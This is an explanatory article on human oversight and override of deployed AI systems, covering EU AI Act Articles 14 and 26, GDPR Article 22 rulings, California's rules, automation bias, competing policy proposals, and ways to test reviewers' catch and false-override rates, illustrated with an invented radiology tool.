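# Human override and oversight of deployed AI systems, and their conflicts with performance goals

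## What oversight of a deployed AI system consists of

Human oversight of an AI system is the assigned work of monitoring the system while it is in use and intervening to reduce harm. Many laws, technical standards and company policies now require it. The best-known requirement is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Two separate requirements often accompany oversight: that people can understand what the system does, and that someone outside the company can check what the company says about it.

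Suppose a clinic uses a software tool that analyzes CT scans of the head and marks those likely to show bleeding. The company that built and supplies the tool is its provider, and the clinic is its deployer. A radiologist looks at each scan and the tool's mark, then signs a report. She is the reviewer, the person who checks the system's outputs and may overrule them.

Suppose an AI tool for detecting bleeds marks a scan, and the radiologist sees from its display that it reacted to a harmless calcium deposit. She can tell because the tool has some interpretability, the degree to which a person can correctly understand why a system produced an output. When she deletes the mark and reports the scan as normal, she makes an override, a human decision that replaces or blocks what the system recommended or was about to do. The provider also advertises that the tool finds 95 of every 100 bleeds.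 This claim has external verifiability if someone outside the company can check it without relying on the company's word. For example, a university hospital might be able to run the tool on its own scans, for which it already knows the diagnoses, and count how many bleeds it finds.

The clinic could have any one of these without the others. If the tool prints only a probability and the provider lets nobody test it, the radiologist can still override it, but she can't see the reasons for its output or check how reliable it is. If the tool shows which bright patch triggered it, but also reorders the emergency queue and gives her no way to change the order back, she can understand the mistake but not correct it. The university hospital might confirm the advertised figure for a completely opaque tool that runs at night with no reviewer on duty.

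### Making the three terms precise

A much-quoted definition of interpretability, which *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) traces to the researcher Tim Miller, is "the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision". The word "correctly" in the definition above adds the requirement that this understanding be accurate, so a coloured overlay that satisfies the radiologist but misleads her does not make the tool interpretable. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) treats interpretability as something nobody can measure directly. Designers can change a model's interface or the number of inputs it uses, and researchers can then measure how well people do tasks such as predicting its output or finding its faults. Interpretability also depends on who needs the explanation. One that suits a regulator looking into a refused loan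 may be useless to an engineer debugging the model.

An override can be formally available but useless in practice. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call such controls "pseudo-options". Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. They argue that an overseer is effective only if they meet four conditions. The person needs the power to change the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation to see a risk and know what would reduce it, control over their own actions (which includes being able to stay attentive), and the intention to do the job properly. A radiologist who has a working delete button but is too exhausted to concentrate does not meet the third condition, and so is not an effective overseer.

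Whether outsiders can verify a provider's claims depends first on how the provider words them. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be judged from evidence and argument. "The tool finds 95 of every 100 bleeds on scans from this type of scanner" meets that definition, while "The tool is safe" hardly does. Secrecy can still hinder checking. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many details of the most advanced systems are legitimately confidential, so publishing more cannot be the whole solution. Instead of having companies assess themselves, they propose independent auditors who see non-public material under controlled terms, as financial auditors do.

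### Approving, watching and reviewing afterwards

Engineers and lawyers use the phrases human "in the loop" and "on the loop" for different arrangements. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead classify the person's causal role by what happens if the person does nothing. If no output can take effect, the person is a gate, like a radiologist who must sign every report before it leaves the clinic. If the output takes effect anyway, though the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is a switch, like an operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. The two can look very similar, but a computer that acts only once a human approves has a gate, while one that gives the human a few seconds to veto before it acts has a switch.

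Some reviewers see an output only after it has taken effect. In the study *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read logs of conversations between students and an AI system and gave feedback on its answers. Such a review can improve later answers, but the student has already read the earlier ones. A reviewer can prevent a mistake only by acting before the output takes effect, however long the review takes. If a clinic holds the night's scan reports until a radiologist has checked them in the morning, she can still do so. Some decisions, such as a car's emergency braking, happen too fast for anyone to interrupt, but a person can adjust beforehand the distance at which the braking triggers. Baum and Laux count this as a further, anticipatory form of control.

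According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having people approve every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest form of oversight, and it decays into rubber-stamping when volume is high. Having people watch for exceptions keeps the work moving but depends on vigilance, which fades. People who set objectives and review only aggregate results can oversee a very large system, but they notice harm to individuals late. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human approval as today's default. Many expected to move towards watching for exceptions as their confidence in the systems grew, but this expectation does not show that the move is safe.

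Baum and Laux also conclude that having to click "approve" on every case does not by itself make someone an overseer. She is a component of the process, and if she clicks without judging, the process runs much as it would without her. They reserve the word "oversight" for the switch role, but grant that one person can hold both roles at once. This definition is probably too strict for everyday usage, since many organisations' oversight consists of approval. The warning is still sound, because a signature on every report does not show that anyone judged the reports.

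### The Dagstuhl framework

So far the clinic's oversight consists of one radiologist, and there is much she cannot see. If the tool misses slightly more bleeds in one group of patients, no single scan will reveal it. In mid-2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a seminar centre in Germany, to work out a fuller arrangement. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting framework. It requires an organisation to assign oversight explicitly, because oversight "does not arise incidentally", and it judges oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. It also divides the work into at least three layers, illustrated with a tool much like the invented clinic's.

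| Layer | Who does it in radiology | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The reporting radiologist | Each scan and the tool's output, continuously | Overrule the output, seek a second opinion, alert the emergency team |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety staff, system designers | Patterns over weeks or months, such as clusters of overrides or a drop in performance after an update | Have the tool retrained, restrict it to certain patients, suspend it |
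| Compliance | Compliance officers and regulators | Audit findings, reports of serious incidents, use outside the approved purpose | Order corrections, impose sanctions, withdraw certification |

The layers depend on one another. If a radiologist keeps deleting the same kind of false mark but doesn't report it, overseers at the systemic layer lack the information they need to act. Filling in the framework's template for an AI system that scores job interviews revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other. The framework is a planning tool, tried on four worked examples (hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and diagnosis). It includes no measurements of whether organisations that adopt it suffer less harm.

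Gaube and colleagues also separate three aims for oversight, in rising order of difficulty. The first is handover, where the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, for example when a patient moved and the scan is too blurred for the tool. The second is error detection, which is harder because the tool may give a wrong output with high confidence and the radiologist has to notice the error herself. The third is synergy, where the person corrects the wrong outputs and keeps the right ones, so that the two together perform better than either would alone. A very suspicious radiologist might detect errors well but still fail at synergy, because she also rejects correct marks. Anyone testing oversight therefore has to say which aim they are testing.

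### What pulls against oversight

A performance goal is a target for accuracy, speed, output, cost or revenue that the system or its staff must meet. Radiology departments, for example, have targets for how quickly a report goes out, and time spent checking makes these harder to meet. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many participants tried to check them all anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops collected experiences and design ideas, so they provide little evidence of how many wrong grades participants missed.

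The same pressure exists for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers largely judge agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as a separate matter. Users meanwhile face repeated permission requests, which lead to approval fatigue, meaning that people scrutinize actions less as they are asked to approve more of them.

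Human review can raise a system's accuracy by catching errors or lower it by overruling correct outputs. Requiring interpretability may reduce accuracy if it rules out the best-performing method, but *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* cites evidence that simple, transparent models can be as accurate as complex ones. Competition tempts developers to cut corners, though Brundage, Avin and colleagues expect that temptation to weaken if each developer can verify that its rivals are not doing so.

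### Bainbridge's irony, and automation bias

One conflict between performance and oversight would remain even without time pressure. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft cockpits that people who study oversight still start from. Designers automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator to watch the automatic system and take control when it fails.

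Taking control requires skill, and skills fade without use. An operator who has spent years watching an automated process may no longer be good at running it by hand. Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more than ordinary skill, and they lack an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. The first generation of operators to monitor automated processes learned the work by doing it, but their successors may never have done it.

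Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, says that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for only about half an hour. Alarms can help, but someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. A deeper difficulty is that a plant installs a computer because the computer decides faster and better than the operator, yet the operator must then judge whether it is deciding well. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". If a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace that a person can follow, even where these are not the most efficient.

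Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training their human operators. A radiologist whose tool is nearly always right, for example, gets less and less practice at reading difficult scans alone. Her remedies include having operators take manual control for part of every shift or practice on a simulator. Where shutdown is simple and inexpensive, she recommends that the system shut itself down. This requires a safe state, in which the stopped system does no further harm, and an aircraft in flight cannot easily reach one. For failures that unfold in seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the plant.

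Her paper makes an argument supported by the studies of vigilance and process control available at the time. How far that argument applies to people supervising modern AI is an open empirical question. Mitchell and colleagues think it applies to agents and cite work on fading skills and critical thinking, though they describe the evidence as still emerging.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect even a reviewer whose skills are intact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms. People overlook problems that the system failed to flag, and they act on advice that is wrong. For example, the radiologist might skim an unmarked scan and miss a bleed, or believe a false mark and diagnose a bleed that is not there. Researchers can isolate the second form by recording a person's judgement before and after the machine's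 output appears, and counting how often a wrong output overturns a correct first judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, takes this method from an earlier review. The size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and whether people must answer for their decisions. Experts are also susceptible, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a review which found that training alone does not prevent the errors. The EU's AI Act names the bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) finds that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes.

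### Kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

Theoretical work like Bainbridge's can identify how oversight might fail, but not how often. Experiments can measure failure rates, because the experimenter knows which outputs are wrong and can vary one condition at a time. But the conditions are artificial, since participants often work for an hour on an unfamiliar task, see far more errors than they would on the job, and harm nobody by missing one.

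Records of real decisions come from cases with real stakes, but they often don't show what the right answer was. If the radiologist overrules the tool and sends a patient home, the clinic may never learn which of them was right. The problem is worse in usage data, such as logs of how often people approve an agent's actions. These data cover many more cases, but as *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* points out, a recorded acceptance does not establish that the accepted work was correct.

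Lawsuits and accident investigations can reconstruct a single failure in great detail, but because they start from cases where harm occurred, they cannot show how often the same arrangement worked. Bainbridge saw a related difficulty in data on designers' errors, because people report some types more readily than others and disagree about where an error began.

Outside auditors can examine material that no other oversight method covers, but usually on terms the company has negotiated. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. The systems also keep changing, so an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

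## What laws and draft standards require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act governs how providers build human oversight into high-risk systems, and Article 26 governs how deployers staff and run those systems. The Act has two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III covers sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and the administration of justice. Annex I covers AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under EU product law, such as many medical devices. The invented clinic's bleed detector would probably fall under Annex I.

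### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 first requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The article then lists five things the system must enable overseers to do, each only "as appropriate and proportionate".

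Point (a) requires overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when it malfunctions. The radiologist might need to know, for example, that her tool performs badly on patients who have recently had brain surgery. An inspector could ask her which scans the tool handles poorly and compare her answer with the provider's performance data.

Point (b) covers automation bias. The provider must enable overseers "to remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the output, but the clause does not expressly require them to rely on it less. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to print a warning. They argue that a provider that never checks whether its warnings work has not complied, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

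Proving a breach of point (b) would be hard on either reading, because awareness is a state of mind and a single bad decision is rarely enough to show that automation bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers were told about the bias or check time stamps for suspiciously quick decisions. They also note that a provider worried about point (b) could design its system to make overseers doubt its outputs, so that they reject too many. Those errors would harm the deployer and the people whose cases the overseers got wrong.

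Under point (c), overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". This requires less than interpretability. A radiologist has interpreted a score of 0.7 correctly if she knows that seven in ten scans with that score contain a bleed, even if she does not know why this scan received it. The word "available" also seems to allow for systems whose workings nobody can yet explain.

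Under point (d), an overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act does not define these verbs, but they suggest different controls. The radiologist disregards a mark by reading the scan as if the mark were not there. She overrides it by replacing the tool's finding with her own, and reverses it by undoing something that has already happened, such as a patient's move to the back of the queue. A product could easily let her disregard and override its output without letting her reverse it.

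Point (e) requires a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Switching off a tool that reorders the emergency queue may not be enough, because the queue could stay in the wrong order. A safe state might be one where the queue returns to order of arrival and staff receive an alert. Engineers can test whether a system meets this requirement by stopping it mid-task and recording what happens.

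Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. An inspector could check the records for two confirmations time-stamped before each action, but these would not show whether the second person simply copied the first. A large exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the rule does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can do great harm.

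Even complete records may not show whether an overseer decided correctly. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from earlier research, in which a provider states that its hiring system selects every group at no less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the output fails the provider's own test. With numbers this small, the overseer might still judge the selection fair. The provider's threshold does not bind the overseer, because EU non-discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. An inspector could establish that the overseer saw the warning and had the power to act, but would struggle to say whether leaving the list unchanged was an error.

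Article 14 does not apply to some systems because their own providers classify them as low-risk. Under Article 6(3), a system for one of the Annex III uses is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that, through automation bias, a tool meant to support decisions can end up determining them, and that Article 14's safeguard against the bias then never applies. The Commission's draft guidelines may narrow this gap. Bauer (2026) reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that, under these guidelines, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output.

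### The deployer's duties and the new dates

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when a system listed in Annex III helps make decisions about them.

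Training certificates and job descriptions can show competence and authority, at least on paper, but "support" is vaguer. Article 26 sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. A clinic could appoint a well-qualified radiologist with full authority to overrule the tool, then give her so many scans that she rarely has time to do so. A regulator could argue that she lacks the necessary support, but could not cite a numerical limit in the Act.

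Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, reads the two articles together as requiring a person who can override the system, not just be present. He observes that outsiders can see whether a company appointed and trained someone, but that this is poor evidence of whether the person could catch a mistake. This is a real difficulty, but he probably overstates it when he says that a regulator can verify the ability no better than a client can, since a regulator could require a company to test its reviewers.

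None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The regulation attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance and to delays in setting up national authorities, which together threatened to raise compliance costs.

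The Omnibus also lets a provider keep selling a model without meeting the new requirements if it lawfully put at least one unit on the EU market before the relevant date and the design has not changed significantly since. It also allows the Commission to limit specific requirements, including those of Article 14, for products in the main part of Annex I if existing product law protects people at least as well. The Commission must adopt the rules for this by 2 August 2027. Medical-device rules might therefore apply to the bleed detector on some points instead of Article 14.

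The regulation also weakened the Act's general duty on staff training. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The Act keeps its stricter duty towards overseers. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a later copy of the law that includes the new dates, still requires them to have competence, training, authority and support.

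### The draft European standard

Article 14 leaves practical questions open, such as how quickly an overseer must be able to react and how a provider should check for automation bias. The EU expects to settle them through harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has listed a standard, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, public authorities would then have to show that the system does not comply.

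The standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is a draft. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN sells the draft to anyone and provides the table of contents for free. The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but not what it requires. The right-hand column of this table lists the headings that are closest to each part of Article 14, judging by their wording. An annex to the draft sets out the official correspondence.

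| Part of Article 14 | What overseers must be able to do | Closest headings in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand limits, monitor, notice malfunctions | Continuous monitoring measures; instructions for use |
| 4(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Awareness of automation bias; testing for automation bias |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Output interpretation support; training material |
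| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system; disregard, override or reverse its output | Disregard; override; reverse |
| 4(e) | Stop the system in a safe state | Safe state transition |
| 5 | Have two people confirm a biometric match | Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs; manual reviewer independence mechanisms |

Several headings in DIN's table of contents go beyond the Act's wording. Disregard, override, reverse and safe state each have their own clause under "functional requirements", which suggests that a provider will have to account for each function separately. The biometric part has a clause on keeping the reviewers independent, which two time stamps alone would not show. Testing for automation bias and awareness of it have separate headings. Laux and Ruschemeier had doubted that standards bodies would want to impose costly tests of the bias on every high-risk system.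 The headings don't show whether the draft requires such tests for every system, because standards usually distinguish what a company "shall" do from what it "should" do.

The draft links oversight to risk management. Its headings on this subject include the identification of risk scenarios, "reaction timeframe", "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" and "overload and conflict". A reaction timeframe is presumably the time a person has to prevent harm after something goes wrong, which a provider could compare with how long trained people take to respond. The clause on infeasibility appears to cover cases such as a car's emergency braking. "Overload" is potentially the most important heading for performance goals, since neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions workload. If the clause led providers to state a maximum caseload in their instructions, a deployer such as a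 clinic would have to follow it, because Article 26 requires deployers to use the system as instructed.

The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. The list omits approval of each output before it takes effect, although practitioners describe such approval as today's default. Approval seems to appear in the biometric part, where one clause concerns technical means of preventing unreviewed identifications. Its absence from the list fits Baum and Laux's view that approval alone is not oversight. The full text may deal with approval under another heading.

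StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, in any sector. Yet deployers control many causes of automation bias, such as workload. The draft has a section on measures for deployers to carry out, with a clause on "limitations on residual risk". That clause may limit how much risk a provider can leave to its customers. Without such a limit, a provider could respond to a dangerous flaw by telling customers in the manual to review the system's output carefully, instead of fixing it.

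Several steps remain before the standard has legal force. In CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two European bodies responsible announced that they can temporarily skip the formal vote on a draft if its public consultation goes well, and save the comments for the next version. If the oversight draft takes this route, criticism submitted in 2026 would not change the first edition. The Commission would then review the standard before listing it in the Official Journal. So far the bodies have published one standard in support of the Act, on providers' quality management (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has a provisional guideline on oversight that companies can use in the meantime.

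*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists drawn from Article 14 with empirical tests of oversight. A checklist might cover whether there is an override button and whether staff have been trained. It costs little and gives companies a clear answer, but a system could pass while its overseers miss most errors. The checklist could also grow without end, since there is always another required skill or limit on shift length to add. Testing the overseers' performance would come closer to the Act's aim of reducing harm, but it would cost more and, as in the hiring example, the right answer would be hard to establish.

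### Meaningful human involvement in data protection law

The EU had a rule on human involvement before the AI Act. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

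The word "solely" might let a company escape the rule by having an employee click "confirm". European data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines they revised in 2018, which require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. It must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Like Article 26, the guidelines address authority and competence, but they also cover what the person does in the individual case. Proof is again difficult, and Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to establish that a human really made a decision.

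The EU's Court of Justice closed part of the loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after seeing a poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a score that was too low led to refusal in almost every case. The judges also reasoned that nobody would otherwise be answerable under Article 22, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA said it had not made a decision.

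After SCHUFA, an organisation cannot rely solely on a person's formal power to reject a score. What people do with the score also matters, so records of their decisions are relevant evidence. But a high rate of agreement proves little by itself, because loan officers who follow a score 99 times in 100 may be deferring to it blindly or checking it properly and finding it sound.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that complying with the AI Act does not guarantee compliance with Article 22. A bank could appoint competent staff, train them about automation bias and give them full authority to depart from the score. But if the score decides the outcome in practice, the decision may remain automated. European data protection authorities were more hopeful in a 2021 opinion on the draft AI Act, where they said that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for the Article 22 right. The two views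 are compatible if "qualified" means that the overseer really influences outcomes.

A second ruling, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, addressed what a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances too weak. The customer asked how the check worked, and Dun & Bradstreet invoked trade secrecy. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company might meet this requirement by showing how different personal data would have changed the result.

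Under the Court's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did. The company can still protect its secrets from competitors, but it cannot decide alone what counts as a secret. This gives some external verifiability, but only case by case and only for people who complain.

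### California's three conditions

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology define what counts as human involvement. The state's privacy agency adopted the rules, which took effect in January 2026. Businesses already using the technology for significant decisions, including those about loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare, must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

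This definition has an advantage over Article 14 because it requires review and analysis, whereas Article 14 only requires the provider to enable people to act. A California business does not satisfy the definition if its staff have full authority to act but never look at the file. An inspector could check whether the reviewer opened the other documents and how long they spent on them. The definition still includes no measure of success, so a reviewer who studied every file but missed all the errors would meet all three conditions.

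The two legal systems also attach opposite consequences to human involvement. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs human oversight as well as the Act's other safeguards. In California, sufficient human involvement takes the technology outside the definition, so people lose the notices and the right to opt out they would otherwise have. Businesses therefore have a reason to appoint reviewers and to make their review look more thorough than it is. GDPR Article 22 creates a similar incentive, which the SCHUFA ruling reduces by making the article's application depend on the score's actual influence.

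### Whether to repair oversight requirements or replace them

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks requirements of this kind can do harm even when organisations obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require officials to keep discretion, and some require oversight to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them depend on people being able to catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that research shows people mostly cannot. People defer to bad advice, override good advice, and do not reliably improve when given explanations.

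Green's second and more original argument is that requiring ineffective human oversight wastes effort and legitimises flawed algorithms, making them easier to adopt without fixing them. An agency can answer concerns about an unreliable tool by saying that an official always has the final word. When the tool then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official, who had little chance of noticing the error and no part in choosing the tool.

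Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to give evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. For example, a welfare office that wanted software to flag suspected fraud would first have to test whether its caseworkers can recognise when the software has flagged someone wrongly. If they could not, the office could no longer use the promise of human review to justify the software.

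Under this proposal, the old process continues during testing and public approval, and unaided officials make mistakes too. If an agency needs evidence only for the new system, it may keep an old process that is worse. Evidence gathered before deployment also goes out of date when the provider updates the system or staff become used to it. Green's survey was about governments. The demand for evidence would also work well for a clinic buying a scanner tool, but public approval would be an odd requirement there.

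In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux accepts much of Green's diagnosis but would keep the human overseer. He agrees that overseers are often unreliable, because they lack competence or have bad incentives, and compares them to public officials, whom democracies also do not simply trust. Democracies limit officials' powers and terms, require them to give reasons, and have groups make important decisions. Laux would apply similar principles to oversight, so that it can tolerate the failure of any one person. Requiring two people to confirm a biometric match is a small example.

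Laux and Ruschemeier consider an early amendment of Article 14's oversight rules unlikely, so they propose changing the standards instead. They suggest a clause requiring companies to follow current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias, and to update their practices as the research changes. The "gold standard" would be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, and a checklist approved by psychologists would be a cheaper alternative. They acknowledge that industry may capture the standards process and that the research is uncertain.

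Green would allow human oversight where an agency has evidence that it works, and Laux and Ruschemeier regard such evidence as the ideal. They differ mainly over what happens when the evidence is missing. Under Green's scheme, the agency may not use the system. Under a standard that can be met with a checklist, the provider can sell the system, and the law presumes that its oversight is adequate. This is very close to the false reassurance Green describes. The repair therefore resolves his objection only if the standard requires companies to measure how well their overseers perform and to act on poor results.

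## How override can be tested, and when it improves decisions

Before a company can measure how well its overseers perform, it has to break the statement "a human can override the system" into testable claims. There are at least five, and a system can satisfy some while failing others.

| Claim | How to test it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists and works | Use it on the running system, including at busy times | Share of attempts that change the outcome |
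| The reviewer notices errors | Give her wrong outputs | Catch rate: the share of wrong outputs she overrides |
| The reviewer leaves correct outputs alone | Give her correct outputs | False override rate: the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides |
| The reviewer acts in time | Time her decisions | Share of decisions she makes before harm would occur |
| The system stops safely | Stop it in the middle of a task | Time to halt, and whether the result is a safe state |

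*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, proposes indicators of this kind, including regular halt drills. It also proposes comparing the median review time with the time available, and the reviewer's override rate with the machine's error rate. If the bleed detector errs on 4 scans in 100 and the radiologist has not overridden it all year, she is not really reviewing its output.

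The catch rate means little without the false override rate. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal-detection task in which the overseer gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. An overseer who steps in on weaker evidence catches more errors but also overrules more correct outputs. They also distinguish between information that never reached the overseer, information she failed to notice and information she misread. The right fix for a low catch rate depends on which of these happened. For example, a clearer display will not help a radiologist who sees the evidence but misinterprets it.

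### Checks on documents and checks on behaviour

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's duties into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification activities, so that an assessor can check whether the duties are met. It classifies each activity as either a control, which concerns process (such as a document, a governance structure or an organisational safeguard), or a test, which measures how a system behaves under specified conditions.

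They classify all seven activities under human oversight as controls. In three of them, an assessor confirms that a person can take control of the system at any time, that operators can supervise it and intervene, and that the organisation has documented its oversight arrangements. Three more check that users can give or refuse consent, set preferences, and switch AI functions on or off. The last checks that tamper-evident logs record what the system did. They also count as a control the robustness check that the system can hand over to a person when it fails.

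For the technical requirements, the mapping includes stress tests, simulated attacks and "chaos engineering", in which engineers deliberately inject faults into a production-like environment to see whether the system copes. It includes no comparable test of the reviewer.

Assessing some of the seven controls could still involve observing behaviour. An assessor might confirm manual override by taking control of a running system, or might just read the manual. The governance check needs only a document, and logs record what happened but not whether it was right. Even a thorough assessment of all seven controls would not measure how many errors a reviewer catches.

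The paper's case study has the same gap. Scania, a Swedish vehicle manufacturer, is developing an AI system that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. The entry for manual override records that engineers and operators can override the system's decisions and relabel its data during development. The entry for supervision records that engineers verify logged outputs before these feed into final decisions. The documentation is to include the system's detection rate and its speed under heavy traffic, but no detection rate for the engineers. Buscemi and colleagues invite others to extend the mapping, which they do not present as exhaustive. A catch rate and a false override rate would be obvious additions, especially since the draft European standard has a heading on testing for automation bias.

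*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests a compromise in which a company starts with a checklist and runs an empirical test if the result is not clear enough. But a system can pass a checklist while its overseers perform badly, so where a missed error could kill someone, the company should probably run the empirical test whatever the checklist shows.

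### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is a planted-error test, which inserts known errors into a reviewer's work and counts how many she catches. At the invented clinic, it might go like this:

1. The clinic collects old scans whose diagnoses it has established without the tool, for example from later operations.
2. On some of them it falsifies the tool's output, by adding a mark where there is no bleed or removing one where there is. It leaves the output correct on the others.
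3. It mixes both kinds into the radiologist's normal queue, where they look like any other scan.
4. It records whether she overrides each output and how long she takes.
5. It then tells her which scans were part of the test, and makes sure that none of these reports reaches a patient's file.

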